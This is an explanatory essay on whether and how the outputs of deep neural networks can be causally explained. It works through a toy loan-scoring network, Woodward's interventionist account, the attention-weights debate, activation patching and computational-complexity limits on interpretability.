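# Causal explanation and transparency as goals for explaining the outputs of deep neural networks

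## What does it mean to explain one output of a neural network?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input may be a loan application, a medical scan or a typed question, and the output a decision, a diagnosis or a reply. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside them until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so the engineers do not write the rules that connect input to output. When a network's output is a refused loan or a flagged scan, the people concerned often want to know why.

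Researchers who try to explain the outputs of neural networks have pursued two goals. The first is causal explanation, which identifies the factors that, had they been different, would have changed a particular output, and shows how they would have changed it. The second is transparency, which means openness about the system as a whole: its purpose, data, design, general workings, measured performance and use. A company can be quite transparent about a system without being able to account for any particular output.

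### How a network computes

A very small network is enough to show the parts. Suppose a lender's network takes two inputs, an applicant's debt d (in some convenient unit) and number of missed payments m. Between input and output sit two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, d − 1)

h2 = max(0, d + m − 4)

The score is h1 + h2, and a score of 1 or more means refusal.

Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. In h1, debt has a weight of 1 and missed payments a weight of 0. In h2, both have a weight of 1 and the constant is −4. A unit's activation is the number it produces for one input, so activations can differ between applicants even though the weights stay the same. For an applicant with d = 3 and m = 2, the activations are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, the score is 3, and the network refuses the loan.

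Large networks repeat this sort of arithmetic across many layers and millions or billions of weights. Engineers can print out every weight and activation, but they cannot read off the printout what the network has learned. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course. It adds that nobody feels they grasp how the finished network works once training has produced its millions of weights.

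A network's outputs are hard to explain because its weights come from training. If a loan officer writes "refuse when debt reaches 2", someone chose the 2 and can defend it. Training settles on a weight because it reduces error on the examples, without giving it a meaning. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same reason for the difficulty. It cautiously suggests that any trained network should have a description shorter than the full list of its weights and activations, though people may not find that description satisfying.

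### What people want explained

Someone who asks "why?" about the refused loan may want to know what in this application led to this output. They may instead be asking about the trained model, for instance how it treats debt across all applicants and how often it is wrong. Or they may be asking about the decision to build and use it, including why the lender lets a network decide on loans at all and who is responsible for the results.

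A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) uses the case of Nora, a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output, may show which patterns in her file mattered, but it gives no reason to trust the prediction. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, makes finer distinctions between explanations that expose a model's inner mechanism, make an output understandable, support stable expectations about the model's behaviour, or justify its use in a social setting. Yao also draws on the computer scientist Kieron O'Hara's point that a model has no power to decide anything on its own. The lender's network produces a score, but people at the lender arranged for that score to count as a refusal, and an explanation of the network alone leaves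 them out.

The answer also has to suit the person asking. Yao, drawing on a survey of what different groups expect, reports that users want usability and trust, people affected by a decision want fairness, developers want verification and better performance, and regulators want trustworthiness and accountability. We can count the affected people as users, since both depend on a system they did not make, and group regulators with the auditors who inspect systems from outside. The refused applicant may want to know what to change. An auditor may care more about whether the lender treats similar applicants alike, and a developer about whether h2 does anything useful.

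Causal explanation applies most directly to a single output, while the several kinds of transparency concern the model and the decision to use it.

### What-if questions and interventions

The most influential account of causal explanation comes from the philosopher James Woodward. He holds that an explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had taken other values. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) adopts this account and refines it for machine learning.

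According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation needs a true causal generalisation that links the causes to the effect, and the values the causes actually had, from which the outcome follows. The generalisation must also give the outcomes that would have followed from other values. This last condition excludes irrelevant facts. For example, a man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

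The generalisation for the lender's network is that it refuses everyone with a debt of 2 or more, and refuses people with less debt if they have missed enough payments: at least three at a debt of 1.5, four at a debt of 1, and five at no debt. Together with the fact that d = 3, this explains the refusal. It also determines the network's decision for every other applicant. A bare counterfactual states only what the output would have been if something had been different, such as "with a debt of 1.5 you would have had the loan". That statement is true, but it does not give the debt at which refusal begins, or show that a third missed payment would have lowered it.

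Some explanations explain more than others. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the speed it would have had if the Earth were heavier or the body much farther away, so it explains more. A generalisation that holds only over a limited range can still explain what happens within that range, as Hooke's law does for a spring until someone stretches it too far.

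To find out which what-if claims are true, one has to change things in the right way. Barometer readings go together with storms because air pressure drives both, and forcing the needle down brings no storm. Woodward's term for the right kind of change is an intervention: setting one part of a system to a chosen value from outside, so that any change in the result comes through that part. His own encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, lists four conditions. An intervention on X, made in order to learn whether X causes Y, must

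- be the only thing that fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes;
- not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
- not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
- leave the other causes of Y at their existing values, except those on the path that runs through X.

A drug trial without a placebo group can violate the second condition, because giving patients a pill may help them even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer violates the third condition.

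The lender's network illustrates how easily one can misidentify a cause. Suppose a developer tests whether h1 is responsible for the refusal by comparing the applicant with another whose debt is 1. For that person h1 is 0 and the network approves the loan, so h1 seems responsible. But the lower debt has also reduced h2 to 0, independently of h1. If the developer keeps the original applicant and overwrites only h1 with 0, h2 stays at 1, the score falls to 1, and the network still refuses the loan.

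Overwriting of this kind is routine on a computer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a whole feedforward network as a causal model in which the input comes from outside, each layer is a function of the layer before, and nothing inside is random. Setting a unit to zero then replaces one equation with a constant. Activation patching does the same with a more natural value, an activation copied from a run on a different input. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) nonetheless deny that such changes to one part of a large language network can meet Woodward's standard.

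### Why this output and not that one

A what-if question needs a point of comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, counts this among the most important findings for the field. When people ask why an event happened, they are asking why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't say what the alternative is.

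Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses a program that labels pictures of animals to show how explaining an output differs from explaining why the program gave that output rather than another. The beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour might explain why it labelled a picture "crow". But magpies also have beaks and feathers, so a more useful explanation of why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie" would cite a feature that differs between the birds, such as the magpie's white markings. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This makes explanations shorter because they leave out whatever the two cases share.

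Miller distinguishes two forms of the question. In one, the alternative is imaginary, as when the applicant asks why the answer was "refuse" and not "approve". In the other, the alternative is a second real case. Suppose a neighbour with a debt of 1 and three missed payments got the loan, and the applicant, with only two missed payments, asks what the difference was. The answer is debt, since the neighbour was approved despite missing more payments.

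Some philosophers doubt that contrast is so fundamental to explanation. Dennis Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about why P happened and Q did not. Lipton replied that this would demand far too much. On Temple's view, explaining why a barn burned down rather than staying up would require the whole causal history of the fire, including the presence of oxygen, and an account of why barns do not usually burn. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) records a milder doubt from David-Hillel Ruben, who suggested that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts without special additions. Even if Ruben is right, the person explaining still has to find out which contrast the questioner has in mind.

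In the lender's case, the explanation depends on the contrast. The applicant was refused rather than approved because debt is 3 and not below 2. Missed payments made no difference to the refusal, since with d = 3 and no missed payments the score would be 2, which still leads to refusal. But missed payments help explain why the score is 3 rather than 2, because one fewer would have brought h2 to 0 and the score to 2. The applicant may care more about this second contrast if, for example, the lender uses the score to set the date of a second review.

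### Causes in the model and causes in the world

So far "debt" has meant a number that somebody types into the network. An applicant's actual debt is different and has its own causes and effects. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon it models crucial and easy to overlook. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) uses one set of symbols for the true features of an object and another for the values plugged into the algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output, regardless of the causal relations among the true features.

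Beckers shows what goes wrong when people confuse the two, using the example of a bank that grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal three-tenths of income plus an initial deposit, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. A network trained to predict the bank's decisions might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. The input for the box would then be a cause of the network's output, since switching it on changes the prediction to "loan". But advising a refused applicant to take out a box would be absurd, because the box has no effect on their savings. Advising them to build up savings of 45,001 would work at any income, because five times that amount exceeds the threshold.

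Advice that names the right factors can still mislead. Suppose a customer of the same bank has an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000. Savings come to 40,000 and the total to 250,000, so the bank grants the loan. Someone tells the customer that this income and deposit are sufficient. The customer concludes that the savings are no longer needed and spends 20,000, which lowers the total to 150,000, well below the threshold for the loan. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to list both the factors that bring about the result and those that must not be interfered with for the result to hold.

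Researchers disagree somewhat about how to use the term "causal explanation". Beckers reserves it for accounts that guide action in the world, and classes methods that score each input's share in an output as merely associational. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* treats the inputs as causes, but within a technical system. This second usage fits Woodward's test well enough, provided one always states which system the causes belong to.

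Recourse, the steps a person can take to obtain a different decision, depends on causes both in the network and in the person's life. If the first lender's applicant lowers d from 3 to 1.5 and m stays at 2, the score is 0.5 and the network approves the loan. But an applicant who puts all their cash into paying off debt may miss the next bill, which would raise m to 3. With d = 1.5 and m = 3, both hidden units are at 0.5, the score is exactly 1, and the network refuses again.

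### What caused the refusal?

With these distinctions, we can ask the plain question about the applicant with d = 3 and m = 2. The table shows the result of each change when the network computes everything else as usual.

| Change | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | Refusal |
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Set h2 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refusal |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approval |
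| Lower debt to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Approval |
| Remove all missed payments | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refusal |

Neither hidden unit passes the simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test, something is a cause if the result would have been different without it. Either unit alone is enough for a refusal, so removing one doesn't change the output. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the refusal had no cause among the units. Biologists face the same problem when a backup gene takes over from a disabled one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes their solution of combining interventions. If we hold h2 at 0, changing h1 from 2 to 0 does flip the output. By that standard, each unit can cause refusals.

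Whether each unit caused *this* refusal is harder to settle. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, where either would have been enough. Two earlier versions of the definition let us suppose that the lightning never struck. The forest would then burn only if the arsonist dropped the match, so the match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning. Halpern's newer version lets us hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. Neither event alone is then a cause. The cause is the pair, and the match and the lightning are each part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the newer version to the same fire and assigns the match and the lightning a responsibility of one half each.

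The hidden units have the same structure as that fire. The earlier versions of the definition classify h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 as two causes of the refusal, while the newer one classifies them as a single joint cause. No further measurement of the network could decide between these classifications, because both are consistent with every row of the table. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, so he settles for showing that his is useful.

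The puzzle disappears when we consider only the inputs. Debt passes the but-for test, missed payments fail it, and all three versions of the definition give the same answer. But missed payments are ruled out as a cause only if the description leaves out the hidden units. If we add h1 to the variables and set both h1 and m to 0, h2 also falls to 0 and the network approves the loan, although neither change alone would have achieved this. By Halpern's newer definition, h1 and the missed payments are then a joint cause, so a factor that had nothing to do with the refusal becomes part of a cause of it. In Halpern's own examples, adding variables that describe how a fire came about can similarly turn part of a cause into a full cause. He regards this as a merit because he thinks the choice of variables reflects what the people asking care about.

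Philosophers disagree about whether lower-level detail always explains more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal explanation offers smoking and lung cancer as a counterexample. Each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some lung cancer cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them, and smoking is what doctors try to prevent.

A network can likewise be explained at different levels. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output. It can also be described as a three-step circuit that checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Each of the circuit's two intermediate variables stands for a pair of hidden units, and the other four hidden units have no counterpart in the circuit.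 Interventions on the circuit still match interventions on the network, so both descriptions are causally accurate. Geiger and colleagues then rewrite the circuit so that a different intermediate variable computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. The rewritten circuit still computes whether the first two inputs match, but its output does not depend on the result.

The lender's network fits on three lines, and anyone can rerun it with any change they like. Even with all the facts available, what counts as "the cause" of the refusal depends on whether one describes the network by its inputs or its hidden units, and on what one compares the refusal with. The applicant can do something about their debt but not about h1, while a developer who suspects that h2 is faulty needs to know that removing it would not reverse this refusal.

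## Why have some philosophers held that causal explanation of deep networks is impossible?

Some philosophers have argued that the parts of a deep network depend on one another in ways that rule out the interventions a causal explanation needs. They concluded that nobody can check causal claims about a deep network, although anyone can check them for the lender's network with pencil and paper. They based this argument on a dispute among computer scientists about attention, a component of many networks that process language.

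### The dispute over attention weights

In these networks, an early stage called the encoder turns each word of a text into a list of numbers. An attention layer then gives each word a weight, which is never negative, and the weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies each word's numbers by that word's weight and adds up the results, and the network computes its output from the total. Engineers can shade each word according to its weight, and the darkest words look like the reasons for the output. By 2019 many researchers treated such pictures as explanations.

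Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice. One of their networks rated a film review at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), with a high attention weight on the word "waste". Without changing the rest of the network, they found other attention weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same rating. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the rating by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the rating, and that a picture highlighting "waste" is therefore misleading.

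They repeated the search on networks that classified reviews, news and hospital records, answered questions, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. In many cases they found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. They also compared the attention weights with a more direct measure of a word's importance, which is how sharply the output changes when the input for that word changes slightly. For film reviews the average correlation was about 0.37, where 1 means the two measures rank the words identically.

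The encoder probably accounts for much of this. Jain and Wallace mostly used encoders that read a text in both directions, so the numbers for each word also contain information about the words around it. Suppose that after encoding, "waste" and "was" each have the same value, −4. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same total, −4, as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. The results also depended on the task. When a network detected diabetes in a hospital record, the evidence was usually in a few words, and changing the attention weights did change the output.

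In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network still put the text in the same category. In networks that gave weights to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. On each of the four datasets, between 84 and 90 per cent of the texts stayed in the same category whichever weight was removed.

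Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the decision changed. In some networks that weighted hundreds of words, they typically had to remove all or nearly all of the weights. Grimsley and colleagues, whose argument builds on these experiments, put the share at more than 90 per cent in some cases. Serrano and Smith could often change the decision sooner by removing weights in a different order, based on how sharply the output responds to each one. In these cases, the highest attention weights did not identify the smallest set of words that mattered to the decision.

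Part of the reason is that texts repeat information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. A weight may make no difference when removed alone and still be part of a joint cause, as with h1 or h2 in the lender's network.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply mainly to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained networks that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, these did almost as well as networks with ordinary attention. Those datasets could hardly show whether attention explains anything, since the networks didn't need it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them.

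To meet this objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. The second network succeeded at this on film reviews, though its weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a much simpler network that handled each word in isolation. On a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the simple network reached 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones. The ordinary weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter.

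That information doesn't make the attention weights causes of the output, just as a barometer reading is informative about a storm without causing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention, but argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false. This is reasonable if an explanation only has to be plausible. If it has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed, someone still has to show that the output depended on the weights.

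Later work is mixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of imitator for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get it to produce different weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model instructed not to produce a given target. The target's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so attention could hardly explain why the model obeyed in one case and not the other.

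### The argument from surgical intervention

The philosophers Christopher Grimsley and Julia Bursten, with the computer scientist Elijah Mayfield, thought that both sides had missed a deeper problem. Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention is not explanation, but they say this follows from the nature of causal explanation and did not need those experimental results. Their argument, with the extension that Grimsley later gave it, runs as follows:

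1. A causal explanation has to show how the output would change if the factors it cites were different.
2. Only a "surgical" intervention can establish this. It changes one variable while the other relevant variables stay fixed.
3. Attention weights are the last stage of a long calculation. Changing them without controlling the earlier layers is not surgical.
4. The variables in a deep network are so many and so interdependent that nobody can control all of them in the required way.
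5. Deep networks therefore have no causal explanations, and any explanation of them must be non-causal.

Grimsley and colleagues illustrate the second step with two diagrams. In one, A affects C both directly and through B, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the direct effect must hold B fixed. In the other, D affects H only through a series of other variables, so changing D while holding those variables fixed cannot change H. They conclude that surgical intervention cannot explain the relationship between D and H, and regard deep networks as systems of this sort.

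They think that mistaking attention pictures for causal explanations can do practical harm. Applicants may work to change things that make no difference to the decision, developers may try to fix the wrong part of a network, and courts may enforce anti-discrimination law based on a false understanding of what a model does.

Grimsley's companion paper, *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, relies more on the size of networks. It argues that a surgical intervention on any one node is probably impossible, because the node's value "cannot be disentangled" from the values of the others. Unlike the joint paper, it concedes that the two groups of experimenters had shown that surgical intervention on the attention weights is possible, but it holds that nobody can intervene similarly on the rest of the network.

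### What non-causal explanations would look like

Grimsley and colleagues suggest three kinds of non-causal explanation, already studied by philosophers in mathematics and physics, that could be used if causal explanation is unavailable.

*Mathematical explanation* derives a fact about the world from a mathematical one. The standard example is the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk, because a graph of the city's layout has no such path. *Structural model explanation* accounts for a phenomenon with a model and an argument that the model represents the phenomenon well enough. *Minimal-model explanation* shows why most of the differences between systems are irrelevant to some behaviour they share. Grimsley and colleagues think this last approach may suit language networks especially well, because it does not require every part of the mathematics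 to represent a recognisable feature of the system.

In the companion paper, Grimsley is less confident. Mathematical explanation seems to suit a network, which is already a mathematical object, but someone who asks how a network tells strawberries from bananas is also asking how its calculations relate to actual fruit. That relation is unclear, whereas the graph of Königsberg plainly represents the city. Explaining with models raises a different difficulty, because scientists usually use a model to explain something else, and here the trained model is what needs explaining. Grimsley cannot see how it could explain itself.

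Grimsley also does not accept explanations that merely sound right. In an experiment by Harrison and colleagues, one network played the video game *Frogger* while a second, trained on human players' remarks about their own moves, described the first one's moves. Its sentences resembled what a person might have said in the same situation, but they did not report what had caused the first network's moves. The second network also needed explaining.

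The companion paper ends with doubts about the kinds of explanation it recommends, and concludes that philosophers may need to extend their theories of explanation or develop new ones. This need would be more pressing if the case against causal explanation were sound.

### Does the argument hold?

Woodward's requirement that an experimenter hold every other variable fixed belongs to his definition of a *direct* cause. As the philosopher Eberhardt quotes it, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions keep all the other variables at fixed values. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of philosophical theories, lists indirect causes as a separate concept. Woodward defines them too, as contributing causes. To test for one, the experimenter holds fixed the variables off the path from X to Y and lets those along the path respond.

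In the lender's network, debt affects the score only through h1 and h2. If we hold h1 at 2 and h2 at 1 and lower the applicant's debt from 3 to 0, the score stays at 3. By the standard that Grimsley and colleagues apply to D and H, debt could not explain the refusal. Smoking could not explain lung cancer either, since it works through changes in the lungs. The strict test shows only that neither debt nor smoking acts directly on its outcome.

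The attention experiments look better by Woodward's actual standard. Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights, left the encoder's numbers unchanged, and recomputed the output, which fits Woodward's definition of an intervention. Training might never have produced those weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter complained, but an intervention is meant to override whatever normally sets a variable. The experiments therefore support the negative causal conclusion that, in those networks, the output often depended little on how the attention weights were distributed.

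A negative result about attention weights does not extend to whole networks, since the output may depend on other parts. The experiments also suggested better candidates for explanation. Serrano and Smith's alternative ordering found smaller sets of words whose removal changed the decision, and Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much better with other measures when the encoder was simple. Serrano and Smith also warned that they had tested only the final attention layer of text classifiers, and that other forms of attention might behave differently.

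The companion paper's wider claim depends on Grimsley's definition of a non-interpretable system as one for which nobody can establish how the output depends on the parts. It follows that such a system has no causal explanation. But whether deep networks are non-interpretable in this sense is the point in dispute, and calling them "black boxes" doesn't settle it. Earlier in the paper, Grimsley defines an interpretable algorithm as one for which a complete account of the relationships between its steps exists. The program and its weights provide such an account, however long. The argument moves from the claim that people cannot take in all the relationships at once to the claim that nobody can establish any of them.

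Even if people really could not intervene on a deep network, that would not prove that there was nothing causal to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move it to see what happens to the sea. An intervention in Woodward's sense is a change that people need not be able to carry out.

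### Activation patching

In any case, people can carry out such interventions on neural networks. Anyone who has the weights and can run the program can stop it partway, overwrite any activation and let the calculation continue. This disentangles the new value from the others in the sense that an intervention requires. Grimsley concedes that attention weights can be changed surgically, and the same is true of the other activations, since the computer stores and uses them in the same way.

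Activation patching takes the replacement number from a second run. The experimenter chooses two inputs that lead to different outputs and records the network's activations for one of them. The experimenter then runs the network on the other input, replaces an activation with the recorded one, and lets the network recompute everything that depends on it. If the output changes, the replacement caused the change, given the state of the rest of the network.

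In the lender's case, the refused applicant has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Another applicant has the same two missed payments but a debt of only 1, and for this applicant both hidden units are 0 and the network approves the loan. Copying only h1 = 2 from the refused applicant into the approved run raises the score to 2, and copying only h2 = 1 raises it to 1. Either change makes the network refuse the loan. Copying a single 0 from the approved run into the refused one leaves the refusal in place. Experimenters who patch in only one direction can therefore miss a unit that is sufficient for the output but not necessary for it.

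Researchers now routinely intervene in large networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many attention mechanisms called heads, which work in parallel. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch heads off, replace their outputs with average values, or scale their contributions up or down. These methods differ from patching in where the new value comes from, but all override what the network would have computed.

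In 2025, Basile and colleagues identified attention heads associated with particular subjects. When they reversed the contribution of the colour heads in a network that describes pictures, its descriptions left out colours, and when they multiplied that contribution by five, colour words filled the descriptions. Switching off heads associated with countries made a network worse at geography questions without reducing its accuracy on other categories. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic outputs by 34 to 51 per cent, far more than suppressing randomly chosen heads.

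These results contradict the claim that nobody can establish how a deep network's output depends on its parts. Unlike attention pictures, they come from experiments in which the researchers changed the attention heads and observed what happened to the output.

Such experiments still need careful interpretation. Kadem and Zheng warn that setting a head's output to zero can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a failure may reflect the damage more than the head's ordinary role. Replacing the output with its average value reduces this risk but does not remove it. Some backup heads become active only when an experimenter disables another head, which can make the disabled head look unimportant. A single head may also serve several functions, so switching it off would disturb all of them.

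### What survives of the argument

Grimsley and colleagues also make the more modest claim that causal explanation fails when a causal chain contains more relations than the person receiving the explanation can track. This limit applies even to software, where a developer may be able to set any of a billion activations and still be unable to follow how they work together. Serrano and Smith similarly worried that even a correct explanation based on attention would be of little use if the reader had to consider hundreds of words at once.

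However, this is a limit on people, and it applies more to the length of an explanation than to the size of a network. An explanation of one output need not mention every part of the system. "The network refuses everyone with a debt of 2 or more" would be just as easy to follow if the lender's network had a million hidden units, provided it were still true. Researchers have to find out whether a given output has an explanation that is both short and accurate, and how hard that explanation would be to find.

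The practical warning still holds as well. An applicant who sees an attention picture can come to believe that a particular word or number caused a decision, even when changing it would make no difference. Anyone who wants to offer the picture as a causal explanation should first change that word or number and run the network again.

### Can a network be too complex to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), by contrast, argue in *What is Interpretability?* that adding complexity to an explanation may make it worse or harder to understand, but never stops it from being an explanation. Suppose someone deduces an event from a single law and some observations. If we replace the law with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail it, the deduction remains valid, just as a mechanism remains a mechanism when we add more parts.

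They apply this to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on about 41,000 images. In a clinic it agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time. Erasmus and colleagues say that four established theories of explanation all apply to it:

- On the *deductive-nomological* theory, one deduces a classification from laws and particular facts. Here the weights, the layout of the network and the rule for choosing the most probable category serve as the laws, and the numbers in the image are the facts.
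- On the *inductive-statistical* theory, one shows that something was probable. Details of the training and the training images make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
- On the *causal-mechanical* theory, one traces the processes and interactions that led to the result, in this case the signals that pass from layer to layer.
- On the *new mechanist* theory, one describes the parts and activities that regularly produce the result, such as the nodes and the calculations they perform.

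Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation made up of millions of weights would still explain the classification, even though almost no one would understand it, because explaining something is different from understanding it. A student, for example, can repeat a correct explanation before grasping it. On this view, developers who make a network more complex to improve its accuracy may make it harder to understand, but they do not make it less explainable.

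In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez answers that this thesis is either trivial or false. If "explanation" means whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown, the thesis is trivial because every output has one. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject that meaning, since people who ask for explainable systems want an account that somebody can give. If an explanation is instead a true description of what produced the output, Páez holds that the thesis is false because nobody can provide such a description for a deep network. Nobody has direct access to the hidden layers, so nobody can check that the weights in the description are right.

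To support this, Páez points out that many different settings of a network's weights can be equally accurate, and that training data may not single out one of them. For example, if we swap the weights and constants of h1 and h2 in the lender's network, every applicant gets the same score as before. We therefore could not tell from any collection of applications and decisions which version the lender uses.

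The lender's own developers have no such difficulty, because they can read the weights in the network's file. They can also print the activations for any applicant and check each step of the arithmetic. Other weights would have done equally well, but that does not make it uncertain which weights are in the file. Páez confuses the question of which network we would infer from the data with that of which network produced this output. Developers need to answer only the second question, and they can usually do so from ordinary records of which version was running.

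The objection has more force for outsiders. An applicant who sees only a refusal, or an auditor who can only submit test cases, cannot tell which of many equivalent networks produced the answers. If the lender published the weights, outsiders could run the same interventions as the developers, but they would still need some assurance that those weights describe the network in use. The obstacle is lack of access, which the lender could reduce, and it would arise for a three-line network as much as for a deep one.

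Páez also objects that causal talk about networks is only an analogy, because a network is mathematical and numbers do not physically act on one another. The objection is fair against the causal-mechanical theory, which Wesley Salmon designed for physical processes such as collisions. It is weaker against Woodward's theory, which defines causation by whether changing one variable would change another. People can change the stored values in a running program, and its output changes with them. Páez thinks a theory like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice, though it has problems too, and recommends that researchers aim at understanding instead of explanation.

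Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because they think it asks for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they consider irrelevant to whether something is explainable. As a result, they count too much as an explanation. They discuss the claim that some salt dissolved because all "hexed" salt dissolves, where the hex has no effect. They hold that adding such irrelevant premises to a sound deduction makes the explanation worse, but that it remains an explanation. A causal explanation must also identify the factors that would have changed the output.

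A full list of the mammogram network's weights and the numbers in one image does not explain why the network called that image "dense" and not "fatty". The list contains everything someone would need to rerun the network under other conditions, but it does not distinguish the tissue that led to the classification from a patch of background. To explain the classification, someone would still have to change parts of the image, or activations inside the network, and see which changes alter the result.

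## If every part can be altered at will, what still stands in the way?

A single intervention on a network is easy to run. But to turn interventions into an explanation, someone has to choose which of them to try, because there are far more than anyone could run, and then condense the results enough for a person to read while keeping them accurate.

### Too many changes to try

The lender's network has only two inputs. Suppose another lender asks a thousand yes-or-no questions, and a refused applicant wants to know the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the loan to be approved. There are 1,000 ways to change one answer, 499,500 ways to change two, and more than eight trillion ways to change five.

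*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines when a shortcut can replace this search. It compares multilayer networks, whose hidden units work like the lender's, with decision trees, which test one input after another, and perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. All inputs and outputs are yes or no.

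| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that flips the output | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check that certain inputs guarantee the output | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A method is "fast" if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of search problems. Nobody has found fast methods for these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exist. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check once found. For a coNP-complete problem, counterexamples are quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for someone who could solve NP-complete problems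 instantly.

The smallest change that alters a perceptron's output is easy to find because each input adds its own amount to the total. One can rank the answers by how far flipping each would move the total, then flip them in that order until the output changes. In a multilayer network, the effect of changing one answer can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues show that such a network can imitate any logic circuit, so answering a question about a network can require solving a logic puzzle of any difficulty.

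The last two rows concern what Barceló and colleagues call a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. For the first lender's applicant, a debt of 3 is a sufficient reason for refusal. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider among the easiest models to understand.

Circuits are the small parts of a network said to carry out a particular piece of its behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that most versions of the search for them are NP-hard, even in shallow networks. Many remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

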